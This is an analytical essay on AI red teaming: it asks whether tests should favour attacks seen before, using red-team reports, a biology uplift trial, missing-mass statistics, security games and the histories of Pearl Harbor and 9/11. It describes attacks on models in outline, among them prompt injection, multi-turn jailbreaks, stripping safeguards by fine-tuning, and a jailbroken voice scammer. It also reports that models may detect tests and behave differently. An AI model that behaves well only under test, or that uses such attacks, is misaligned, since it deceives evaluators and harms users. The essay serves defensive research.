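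Bullwinkel and colleagues support this lesson with case studies and the phishing research, not a count of how often each method succeeded. A simple attack also isn't always an old one. Writing instructions on a picture is simple, but nobody could attack a chatbot that way until chatbots could read pictures. Indirect prompt injection was also simple and new. Microsoft's experience is therefore a good reason to try simple attacks before complex ones, but a much weaker reason to try familiar attacks before unfamiliar ones.

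The cost of an attack can also change. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, attackers avoid expensive methods because jailbreaking most models currently costs so little. If defenders block the cheap methods, or if AI makes an expensive one cheaper (which Google DeepMind's basket of attacks would track), attackers have a reason to switch. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on the 2022 evidence to argue that costly protection against gradient attacks has little benefit in network intrusion detection. The argument has separate support, because outsiders can't normally see such a detector's gradients, but the observations of attackers are now four years old.

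### Four arguments for following the record

Attackers reuse what works, so many of next month's attacks will resemble last month's. Microsoft's testers found an AI product for processing video that ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a crafted file and potentially reach the service's internal resources. The flaw was already listed in a public catalogue of weaknesses, and a team that looked only for exotic attacks on the model would have missed it. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, note that ordinary red teams deal with easy flaws before complex ones because attackers do the same. Practitioners sometimes go further and say that repeated methods cause most losses. That may well be true, but the phishing study and Microsoft's cases concern which methods attackers use or could use. Neither adds up the damage, and one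 rare attack can do more harm than thousands of common ones.

Testers can also repeat a recorded attack and score the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that ordinary security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to rate for severity, whereas a prompt that gets harmful output from a model once may fail the next time. To check an image generator for gender bias, they submitted each prompt many times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The owner of ordinary software can run a known attack before and after a repair to see whether the repair worked. But a new attack on ordinary software is just as repeatable once somebody has found it, so repeatability is mostly a reason to keep good records.

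Scores can also mislead. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, by Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at the data and testing company Scale AI, gives an example. A team that tries only one jailbreak, and succeeds, will report that the model has a 100% failure rate. If the team also tries 99 jailbreaks that don't work, it will report 1%.

Familiar attacks are easier for defenders to act on. The video product's owners responded by updating FFmpeg and running it in an isolated environment. Warnings about what a future model might do seldom come with a fix like that. Wang and colleagues add that developers can sometimes wait for new attacks to appear, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for new jailbreaks and patch its safeguards before many people exploit them. This works when harm builds up over many requests and monitoring catches it early, but not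 against an attack that does catastrophic damage the first time.

Speculation also has no natural limit, because anyone can invent one more attack. The record of past attacks helps a team justify where it stops, and without that limit researchers can drift towards whatever they find interesting. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on ordinary red teaming. All of the AI papers and none of the ordinary ones involved attacks on an AI component. None of the AI papers reported scanning for ordinary vulnerabilities or exploiting them. Sinha and colleagues also repeat the criticism that jailbreak researchers fail to ask whether an attacker could find the same material through a web search.

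Testers can also set limits without relying on precedent. Wang and colleagues propose that testers ask what the attackers want, how many there are, how much computing power they have, and whether they can keep querying the model. Testers can use the answers to exclude fanciful attacks without restricting themselves to attacks that somebody has already carried out. Sinha and colleagues want attacker profiles based on threat intelligence, which keeps testers closer to the past, but they also want teams to update the profiles frequently as new research appears.

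Asking what real attackers would do can even add attacks to the list. Much research on chatbots focuses on single messages that produce a forbidden answer, but real users hold conversations, and Wang and colleagues report that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to ones that unfold over several turns. Someone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can usually remove its safeguards with a little extra training, so testing such a model only with clever prompts understates the danger. Wang and colleagues also ask testers to anticipate future risks, because a product's safety rules can't cover threats that didn't exist when the rules were written.

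### Models that recognise a test

An unrealistic setting can spoil a test, whatever attack the test uses. Wang and colleagues warn that if testers threaten a model's family, or tell it that some tool will cause real harm, the model may infer that it is in an exercise and "play along". Its misbehaviour then reveals little about what it would do in a real situation. The International AI Safety Report found that some models can notice when they are being tested, and if a model behaves well for that reason, its good behaviour also reveals little.

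Laboratory tests can also overstate how well an attack works. Researchers had reported success rates above 95% for attacks that fool image classifiers without access to their inner workings. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks directly on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than earlier papers had suggested.

These findings support testing under lifelike conditions, the third meaning of "realistic", but not choosing attacks because they have happened before, which is the first. A famous jailbreak may even be easier for a model to recognise as a test if the model's training data included the wording.

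### Too few real attacks to copy

A team that wants to base its tests on past attacks may not find many. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) write in *How Google Does It* that ordinary security has a wealth of data on past breaches, while real attacks on AI were still rare in March 2026. Google, where Fabian directs red teaming, regards AI red teaming as vital for preparedness partly because so few real attacks are on record.

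*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) surveyed supposedly real attacks on AI, mainly from ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems. Academics had carried out some of them without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. A team that weighted its tests by how often an attack appears in such a catalogue would partly be measuring which attacks researchers like to try.

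Google's AI red team copies methods that its threat intelligence colleagues see today and also prepares for attacks that adversaries might attempt in future. It starts with a threat model and uses recent research to separate practical attacks from those still too theoretical. Fabian and Rosenblatt warn that an attack that is fairly harmless today could become devastating. Prompt injection, for example, poses far more risk now that AI agents handle confidential data and take important actions. A tester who judged it by the damage it did to chatbots that only answered questions would have ranked it too low.

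Microsoft's testers also look ahead, despite their advice about simple attacks. They start with a harm the system could cause and work backwards to how an attacker might cause it. When they thought newer models might be unusually persuasive, they jailbroke one and connected it to speech software to make an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that benchmarks are no use for this work because they measure only harms that people have already defined.

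### A trial with 153 beginners

In biology, a lot depends on which attacker the testers expect. A common worry is that AI will coach beginners through laboratory work that used to require training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The participants were 153 people recruited in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together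 modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

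Too few people finished for the trial to show much about the full sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI raising it about 2.6 times. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks gave a best estimate that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4 times, again with an upper limit near 2.6. A very large benefit to beginners from those models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

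The trial also shows why the setting matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked on biology problems at a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A developer that had run only the computer test would probably have expected AI to help more in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

### The argument about tacit skill

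Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a biological weapon depends on it, a chatbot can't simply pass it on. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that tacit knowledge is essential, and so create a false sense of security. They dispute reassuring judgements like the one in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which concluded that public language models did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed.

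Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who made explosives for a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the RAND paper, recounts that he learned largely from online sources and worked through one unexpected problem after another. They think much supposedly tacit skill consists of separate abilities that could be put into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

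One bomb-maker's success is weak evidence, because people who try and give up are less likely to be noticed, and his work was chemistry rather than biology. The conversations with the models show that the guidance was accurate, but not that a beginner could follow it. Hong and colleagues gave newer models to beginners, nearly all of whom failed to complete the core tasks.

Yet some details of the trial favour Brent and McKelvey. More than half of the group without AI succeeded at growing cells, a task that the planners had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill. In the DNA task, the models often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are errors of explicit knowledge, which better models could correct. Tacit skill may still have stopped many participants, but the models' errors were also an obstacle, and they are likely to become less common.

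### What the result leaves open

The trial excluded experts, so it provides no direct evidence about them. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people may gain more from AI, since they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Brent and McKelvey complain that existing benchmarks don't measure help to people who are already skilled. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers help to experts, so a null result for beginners can't show that a model is below it.

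The trial also tested models from mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the participants were still in the laboratory, and the results appeared the following February. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems built for biology that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences and planning experiments. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes AI tools as part of increasingly automated biological work. A beginner whose equipment does the delicate handling differs from the people in the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case. A developer that cut back its biology tests because of this trial would be assuming that future attackers will be untrained and that their tools will be no better than those of 2025.

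## When does past frequency mislead about future attacks?

A team that weights its tests by past attacks assumes that future attacks will come in roughly the same proportions. Statisticians can check part of that assumption by using the record of past events to estimate how often new kinds of event should appear. Their method works for events that happen by chance but is much less reliable when an attacker chooses them.

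### The chance that the next attack is new

Suppose a company has recorded *N* incidents and sorted them into attack classes, and that *n*₁ of those classes appear exactly once. The chance that the next incident belongs to a class outside the record is then approximately

*n*₁ / *N*.

Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, Good (1953) credited the idea to Alan Turing and applied it to animal species, though he expected it to work for vocabulary and chess openings too.

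If 12 classes each appear exactly once in 1,000 incidents, the estimate is 1.2%. If you took each incident out of the record in turn and compared it with the other 999, exactly 12 would look new, because each is the only incident in its class.

Strict prevalence weighting gives unrecorded classes no effort, which is wrong even as an estimate of their frequency. It also tends to overweight the rarest classes in the record. For a class seen *r* times, Good replaces the raw share *r*/*N* with *r*\*/*N*, where *r*\* = (*r* + 1)*n*ᵣ₊₁/*n*ᵣ and *n*ᵣ is the number of classes seen *r* times. If twelve classes appeared once and four appeared twice, each class seen once would count as 2 × 4/12, or two-thirds of an incident. Good would smooth counts this small before applying the formula.

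Software testers can use the same formula. In *STADS* (2018), the events are inputs from a fuzzer, which runs a program on many randomly altered files, and the "species" are the paths those inputs take through the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had turned up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, the estimate was below 1 in a million. These estimates were far steadier than guesses based on the time since the last discovery.

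*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the formula's worst-case average squared error between 0.608/*N* and 0.617/*N*. For 1,000 incidents, that means a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate in the example. A record with only a dozen one-off classes is far from the worst case, so the error should usually be smaller. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the true chance for every possible mix of classes.

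The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides its attacks into classes, and it doesn't give the number of unseen classes. Shakespeare's works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which appear only once. Efron and Thisted (1976) estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more, but they could give no upper limit. Similarly, the 1.2% might come from one unrecorded attack class or from ten thousand very rare ones. If there were ten thousand, a red team that found one would have removed hardly any of the risk.

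### How a rare attack can dominate the expected loss

Let *p* be the chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind, and let *k* be the average cost of such an attack, counting the cost of a usual incident as 1. The expected loss from the next incident is *pk* from unseen kinds plus 1 − *p* from recorded ones, so the unseen kinds' share is

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.012 and *k* = 200, attacks the company has never seen account for 2.4/(2.4 + 0.988), or about 71%, of its expected loss. That is more than twice the expected loss from all the attacks it has seen, even though the new attacks really are improbable. The economist Thomas Schelling accused military planners of a different mistake, confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable.

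The figure of 200 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The share falls to 20% if a new attack costs 20 times as much as a usual one, and to 1.2% if it costs the same. A moderate error in *p* matters less, since halving it to 0.6% still leaves a share of 55% when *k* is 200. A company could estimate *k* from what each kind of attack cost when it first appeared, but it would have few cases, and a single disaster could dominate the average, as SolarWinds did in Google DeepMind's cost figures.

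### Whether a red team could find the attack

Even if unseen attacks cause most of the expected loss, testers may be unable to reduce it much. If the next attack is of a recorded kind, a day spent testing recorded attacks has a chance *f* of finding it in time for a repair. If it is of an unseen kind, a day spent searching for new attacks has a chance *g* of doing so. On average, a day on recorded attacks then prevents a loss of *f*(1 − *p*), and a day on unseen ones prevents a loss of *gpk*.

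If *g* is one hundredth of *f*, the day on unseen attacks saves 0.024*f* and the day on recorded ones saves 0.988*f*. The known attacks deserve the day by a factor of about 40, even though they make up only 29% of the expected loss. The two choices are equally good when

*g*/*f* = (1 − *p*)/(*pk*) = 0.988/2.4 ≈ 0.41.

Searching for new attacks is therefore the better use of the day only if its success rate exceeds about 41% of the rate for known attacks. If the rate stayed at one hundredth, an unseen attack would have to do over 8,000 times as much damage as a usual incident to justify the search. That is a lot for ordinary crime, though one catastrophe among many harmless new attacks could raise the average that far.

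This is the best argument for prevalence weighting, and it holds even if new attacks are important. But it applies only to the next day of testing, because each further day spent on known attacks prevents less loss as testers find and fix them. In the fuzzing campaign, the tool's estimated coverage of the paths it could reach rose from about 78% to 98% between the 12th and the 24th hour, and six more days added only about two points. In the example with *g* at one hundredth of *f*, searching for new attacks becomes the better choice once the team has removed about 98% of the loss from known ones. If *g* were a tenth of *f*, that point would come at about 76%. Any rule for dividing a budget therefore needs an estimate of how easy new attacks are to find, as well as how much loss they would cause.

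### When the attacker chooses

So far the attacks have arrived by chance. Now suppose an attacker can choose between attack A, which made up 95% of past incidents, and attack B, which made up 5%. The defender puts a share *x* of its effort into A and the rest into B. Effort works equally well against both, so A succeeds with probability 1 − *x* and B with probability *x*.

An attacker who follows the historical mix of attacks succeeds with probability 0.95(1 − *x*) + 0.05*x*. An adaptive attacker picks whichever attack is more likely to work.

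| Share of effort on A | Attacker keeps to the 95/5 mix | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 100% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Against the habitual attacker, the defender should put everything into A, and against the adaptive one it should split its effort evenly, so dividing effort in proportion to past frequency is not the best choice against either. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) got a similar result from a more general model in *Nature plays with dice*. A planner defending many sites against chance events should concentrate resources where they do the most good, while one facing a strategic enemy should spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites. Neither solution divides resources in proportion to risk, which is the common practice.

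If the attacker keeps to past frequencies, the even split lets them succeed 50% of the time, compared with 9.5% under the 95/5 split. If *q* is the chance of facing an adaptive attacker, putting everything into A gives an average success rate of *q* + 0.05(1 − *q*), which passes 50% when *q* reaches about 47%. The defender should concentrate on A below that level and split evenly above it. The 95/5 split never beats both options at any value of *q*. This sharp switch depends on every hour of effort being equally useful, and diminishing returns would make a mixture more attractive.

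The attacks may also do different amounts of damage, *D*ₐ for A and *D*ᵦ for B. If the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, the defender should make both attacks equally attractive by setting *x* = *D*ₐ/(*D*ₐ + *D*ᵦ), which doesn't depend on past frequency. For example, if B does four times as much damage as A, A should get one fifth of the effort.

Game theorists call a contest like this, in which the defender commits first and the attacker responds, a Stackelberg game. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems based on it. One chose where police at Los Angeles airport set up checkpoints and sent bomb-sniffing dogs, and the other assigned air marshals to flights. Both assume that the attacker watches the defences before striking, which may not be true. In the two-attack game this makes no difference, because when one side's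 gain is the other's loss, the best strategy is the same whether or not the attacker can watch. Korzhyk and colleagues prove a similar result for a large class of other security games, but it can fail when an attacker hits several targets at once, as an automated attacker might well do. If it could try both A and B, and each succeeded or failed independently, it would still get through 75% of the time against an even split.

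Airport police can move their dogs every day, so an attacker who knows how often the dogs guard each terminal still doesn't know where they are today. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to monitoring computer networks, and explains that random choice helps only because the attacker sees the probabilities but not the outcome. Red teams lack this advantage because the repairs that follow an exercise usually stay in place, and an attacker can probe the system to find out which ones the owner made.

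If an attack C is on neither list, the defender puts no effort into stopping it, so it succeeds every time, whatever the value of *x*. Spreading effort more evenly helps only with attacks that somebody has listed, unless the defences against A or B happen to stop C too. Public AI benchmarks have gaps like this. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) compared three major benchmarks for attacks on language models with a grid of 24 combinations of target and technique. The benchmarks together covered only six combinations, with no overlap. Companies may test more of them privately, but a team that relied on these public benchmarks would miss at least 18, however it divided its time.

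### Do attackers really switch?

The best-known evidence is Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), which analysed international terrorism quarter by quarter from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges there but increased assassinations in the long run. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, other attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so metal detectors did not reduce the total number of attacks.

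The decades-old phishing tricks that Apruzzese and colleagues found are consistent with this if attackers keep using easy methods until a defender blocks them. In that case, weighting by prevalence would work best while common attacks still succeed, and would mislead most once the defender has stopped them. The terrorists in Enders and Sandler's data switched to methods that already existed, so their behaviour is good evidence that attackers adapt but much weaker evidence that they will invent new methods.

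### The argument over terrorism risk

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used probabilistic risk analysis, a method with roots in the study of reactor accidents, to assess the threat of bioterrorism. In its usual form, the method calculates risk as

P(A) × P(S|A) × C,

where P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S|A) is the probability that it succeeds if somebody attempts it, and C is the harm it does. A committee of the National Research Council objected that terrorists watch their targets' defences and choose accordingly, so analysts should model those choices.

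Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the method. They argue that analysts can estimate the probabilities under present defences and revise them when the defences change. Decision-makers should see both estimates, because terrorists may not notice the change. Numbers are also clearer than words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", but the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

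Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that publishing an estimate of which attacks are likely can make it wrong. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood, an attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The attacker would then choose the third, and the attacks ranked most likely would not happen.

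Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may know something that the defender's records leave out. Brown and Cox make up a history of two attacks to show how:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B as with A. In the bottom row, A looks four times as likely to succeed as B only because the elite attackers nearly always used A. A defender who has only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If this pushes attackers towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

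Hedging helps in only some of Brown and Cox's examples. In another, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one or lightly against both. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, light protection against both saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for heavy protection against B alone. If the attacker can learn only a little, concentrating on B is correct. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across everything the attacker might know. This is sensible when the defender can list the possibilities, but it too has trouble with attacks that aren't on the list.

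In a follow-up, Brown and Cox go further and argue that when attackers know more than analysts do, analysts may be unable to assign usable probabilities to the attackers' choices. Other specialists think analysts can still make progress by modelling the attacker. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, tried several methods on the problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge directly what an attacker will do, especially once the attacker adapts, and concluded that models of the attacker's decisions help to break that judgement into parts.

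None of these specialists defends weighting attacks simply by how often they have occurred. Ezell and colleagues want analysts to estimate the probability of an attack, P(A), from what they know of terrorists' motives, intentions and abilities, either alongside the history of attacks or instead of it. The two sides disagree about how well anyone can predict an opponent's choice, but a red team can accept either view without relying on past frequency alone.

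### Attacks that never reach the record

Incident records are not random samples either. An attack enters the record only if somebody notices it and reports it. If class *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of all attacks and defenders detect a fraction *d*ᵢ of them, its share of the record is

*p*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / Σ*p*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all classes. Imagine that stealthy intrusions make up 10% of attacks and defenders detect one in a hundred of them, but detect every other attack. Stealthy intrusions will then account for about one record in 900. A team that weights by prevalence will give them 0.1% of its effort instead of 10%. If defenders detect none of them, the class won't appear even once, and so it can't raise the Good-Turing estimate. That estimate gives the chance that the next recorded incident is new, which may be far lower than the chance that the next attack is.

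*STADS* acknowledges that it has the same limitation. Its estimates cover only the inputs the fuzzer can generate and the kinds of fault its detector can recognise. A month without new findings would therefore give no assurance about an attack that starts with a phone call to the help desk.

Good defences also keep attacks out of the record. *Testing a rational choice model* studied airline hijackings and found that new attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at passenger checkpoints. A planner who then counted recent hijackings might conclude that checkpoints needed less testing, and so weaken the defence that was keeping the number low. Counting over a longer period would include the earlier hijackings, but it would also give less weight to any attack that had appeared only recently. The planner has to use something other than the counts to decide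 how far back to go.

### When new abilities change the odds

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the probability of each kind of event stays constant. *STADS* includes a small example of this assumption failing. Ten minutes into one run, a fuzzer had exercised 70.5% of a program's statements and was statistically forecast to reach 71.7% after another five minutes. It reached 83.3%. This fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that did something interesting, so its own discoveries had changed what it was likely to find next. Most of the other forecasts were within one percentage point.

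In computer security, test weights based on the flaws of 2024 would already be out of date, because AI seems to be changing which attacks are likely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI has measurably affected which types of vulnerability people discover and how fast they find and exploit them. Monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovered allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine.

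Attacks have changed less than the discoveries. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, but attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks rather than to a surge in zero-days. Greig quotes a Google analyst who thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and public announcements because that is easier than finding new flaws. Patching known flaws faster is a good defense against this.

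*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reported a researcher's view, from the security company VulnCheck, that AI was for now helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them. Attackers may have little use for the 99% that have not been exploited, or they may not have got to them yet, and nobody can tell which from a count of past attacks.

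## What does security history show about attacks without precedent?

Defenders can be unprepared for a new attack because nobody thought of it, or because somebody did and the people in charge judged it too unlikely to act on. The first problem calls for better ways of finding ideas, and the second for a better way of choosing among them. The records of a particular surprise often show which problem the defenders had, but counts of past attacks can't.

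### Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, 353 aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, and the airfields around it. They destroyed or badly damaged 18 naval vessels, including eight battleships. More than 2,300 American servicemen died, according to *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, a chapter of the US Army's official history.

In January 1941, months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Secretary of the Navy wrote to the Secretary of War that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet there. Extracts in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened* show that he ranked the dangers by importance and probability, with bombing from the air first and torpedo planes second, ahead of sabotage. British carrier planes had set a precedent two months before his letter, when they torpedoed Italian battleships in the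 harbour at Taranto.

The armed forces had also tested a carrier raid on Oahu in a February 1932 exercise. One aim, according to the Joint Board's *Grand Joint Exercise Number 4, to Be Held in Hawaii, 1932*, was to find out whether the island's defences could repel an attack by air, sea and land. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, who commanded the attacking aircraft, described the result in the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932). At dawn on Sunday 7 February, 150 planes from the carriers Saratoga and Lexington, about forty miles offshore, bombed the airfields and the army barracks. They met little opposition, and all returned. The defenders knew from their instructions that a hostile fleet had left California on 1 February, probably to take Oahu, so only the method and timing of Yarnell's attack surprised them.

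The attackers did worse over the next few days. The umpires ruled that a bomb had wrecked Saratoga's flight deck and that only 52 aircraft were left, though Yarnell thought their rules often gave artificial results. He concluded that, rather than copy his raid, an enemy would more probably base its planes on the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range. He considered it "hardly likely" that any nation would ever have enough carriers to risk them against shore defences, but Japan had ten by late 1941.

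Later retellings make this warning clearer than it was. Old Salt Blog's *When USS Lexington & USS Saratoga Attacked Pearl Harbor in 1932* describes direct hits on all the ships in the harbour, but Yarnell's target list for the raid contained only airfields, gun batteries, barracks and depots. The navy did have other evidence. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* recounts how carrier planes took the defenders of the Panama Canal completely by surprise in a 1929 exercise. In 1938, Saratoga showed that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was feasible.

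### Why the commanders set the raid aside

During 1941 the commanders on Oahu came to worry more about sabotage than about air raids. When Washington warned them on 27 November that war might be close, General Walter Short, who led the army there, chose the lowest of three alert levels, which covered sabotage and unrest but not an attack from outside. His air force kept its planes close together so guards could watch them, which also made them easier to bomb. The same day Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, asked his war plans officer about the chances of a surprise raid on Oahu. The officer answered "none", and nobody present disagreed.

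They assumed that Japan would not risk its carriers while most of the American fleet was in or near Hawaii. A higher alert would also have interrupted training, and Kimmel wanted to get his patrol planes ready for war rather than use them up on partial searches. The American estimate was less foolish than it looks now, because Japan's own naval staff generally opposed the plan until at least late August, and its war games in September suggested that Japan might lose two carriers and a third of the planes in the raid.

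Americans also had worse reasons for doubting that Japan would attack. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for intelligence officers, Northridge recalls a popular belief that Japanese eyesight was too poor for flying or bombing. Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, said that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, replies that Japan's leaders saw only two alternatives to war, economic suffocation or the surrender of their empire on the Asian mainland. They chose war, which ended in the disaster Acheson foresaw. Testers who ask what a sensible attacker would do can make the same mistake as Acheson, because they have to guess what the attacker would lose by doing nothing.

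The attack on Pearl Harbor used a torpedo design that was probably new to the defenders. The harbor was too shallow for ordinary torpedoes dropped from aircraft, and the Japanese navy solved this only in early October 1941, by adding wooden fins. But an American red team didn't need to foresee the fins to find the weakness. Almost half of the deaths followed from a single bomb that hit the battleship Arizona.

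The defenders did well at what they had practised. The army had rehearsed against an invasion so often that, when the bombs fell, one officer felt that taking up positions was just another drill. Short had also ordered radar crews to work from four to seven each morning, when a carrier strike was most likely according to earlier studies. Just after seven, one crew spotted the first wave about 130 miles away and reported it, but the lieutenant who took the call assumed the planes were American. The studies had led to a way to detect a raid, but the commanders had not made sure that anyone would act on a detection. A mock raid against the radar network could have exposed that gap.

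In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how a government that could read Japan's secret codes came to be so unprepared. Wohlstetter answered that the useful clues ("signals") arrived among many irrelevant or misleading ones ("noise"). In a later paper, excerpted in SKMurphy (2018), Wohlstetter adds that a signal is particularly hard to hear when you are listening for a different one. After the event, people forget the noise, and the signals seem obvious.

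Thomas Schelling's foreword to the book describes how planners come to overlook a possibility. They haven't considered it seriously, so it looks strange. Because it looks strange, they think it improbable, so they don't consider it seriously. They end up preoccupied with a few dangers that are "familiar rather than likely", and because their reasoning is circular, they have no occasion to discover the mistake. Pearl Harbor fits this account imperfectly, since American officers had considered a carrier raid seriously, practised it and ranked it first, then let it become unfamiliar again as they turned to other dangers. A red team therefore can't assume that planners will keep considering an attack after it has been tested once.

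### The September 11 attacks

On 11 September 2001, 19 members of al Qaeda hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Evidence in the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) shows that several officials had imagined something close to the attack, although the Commission partly blamed a failure of imagination.

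In August 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office listed a suicide hijacking among the operations that Osama bin Laden's followers might attempt. Its analysts judged this unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of imprisoned allies. They inferred al Qaeda's aims from the usual purpose of a hijacking. Hijackings and suicide attacks both had precedents, including al Qaeda's own suicide truck bombings, but the combination was new.

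Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, had tested a version of it the year before. In his paper exercise, terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, filled it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president's instructions on when to shoot. They had no procedure for getting those instructions, and the exercise ended without a clear solution.

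NORAD, the American and Canadian command that defends North American airspace, had also practised against aircraft used as weapons. According to History on the Net's *The 9/11 Commission*, which reproduces part of the inquiry's report, NORAD regarded cruise missiles as the dominant threat. Its exercises with hijacked aircraft assumed they would come from overseas, which would give the defenders time to identify and intercept them. The planners dropped a proposed exercise in which a hijacked airliner from abroad crashed into the Pentagon, because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract from their main scenario, a war in Korea. Even that exercise might not have revealed the difficulty that mattered in 2001, when the hijackers boarded at American airports and left the defenders very little time.

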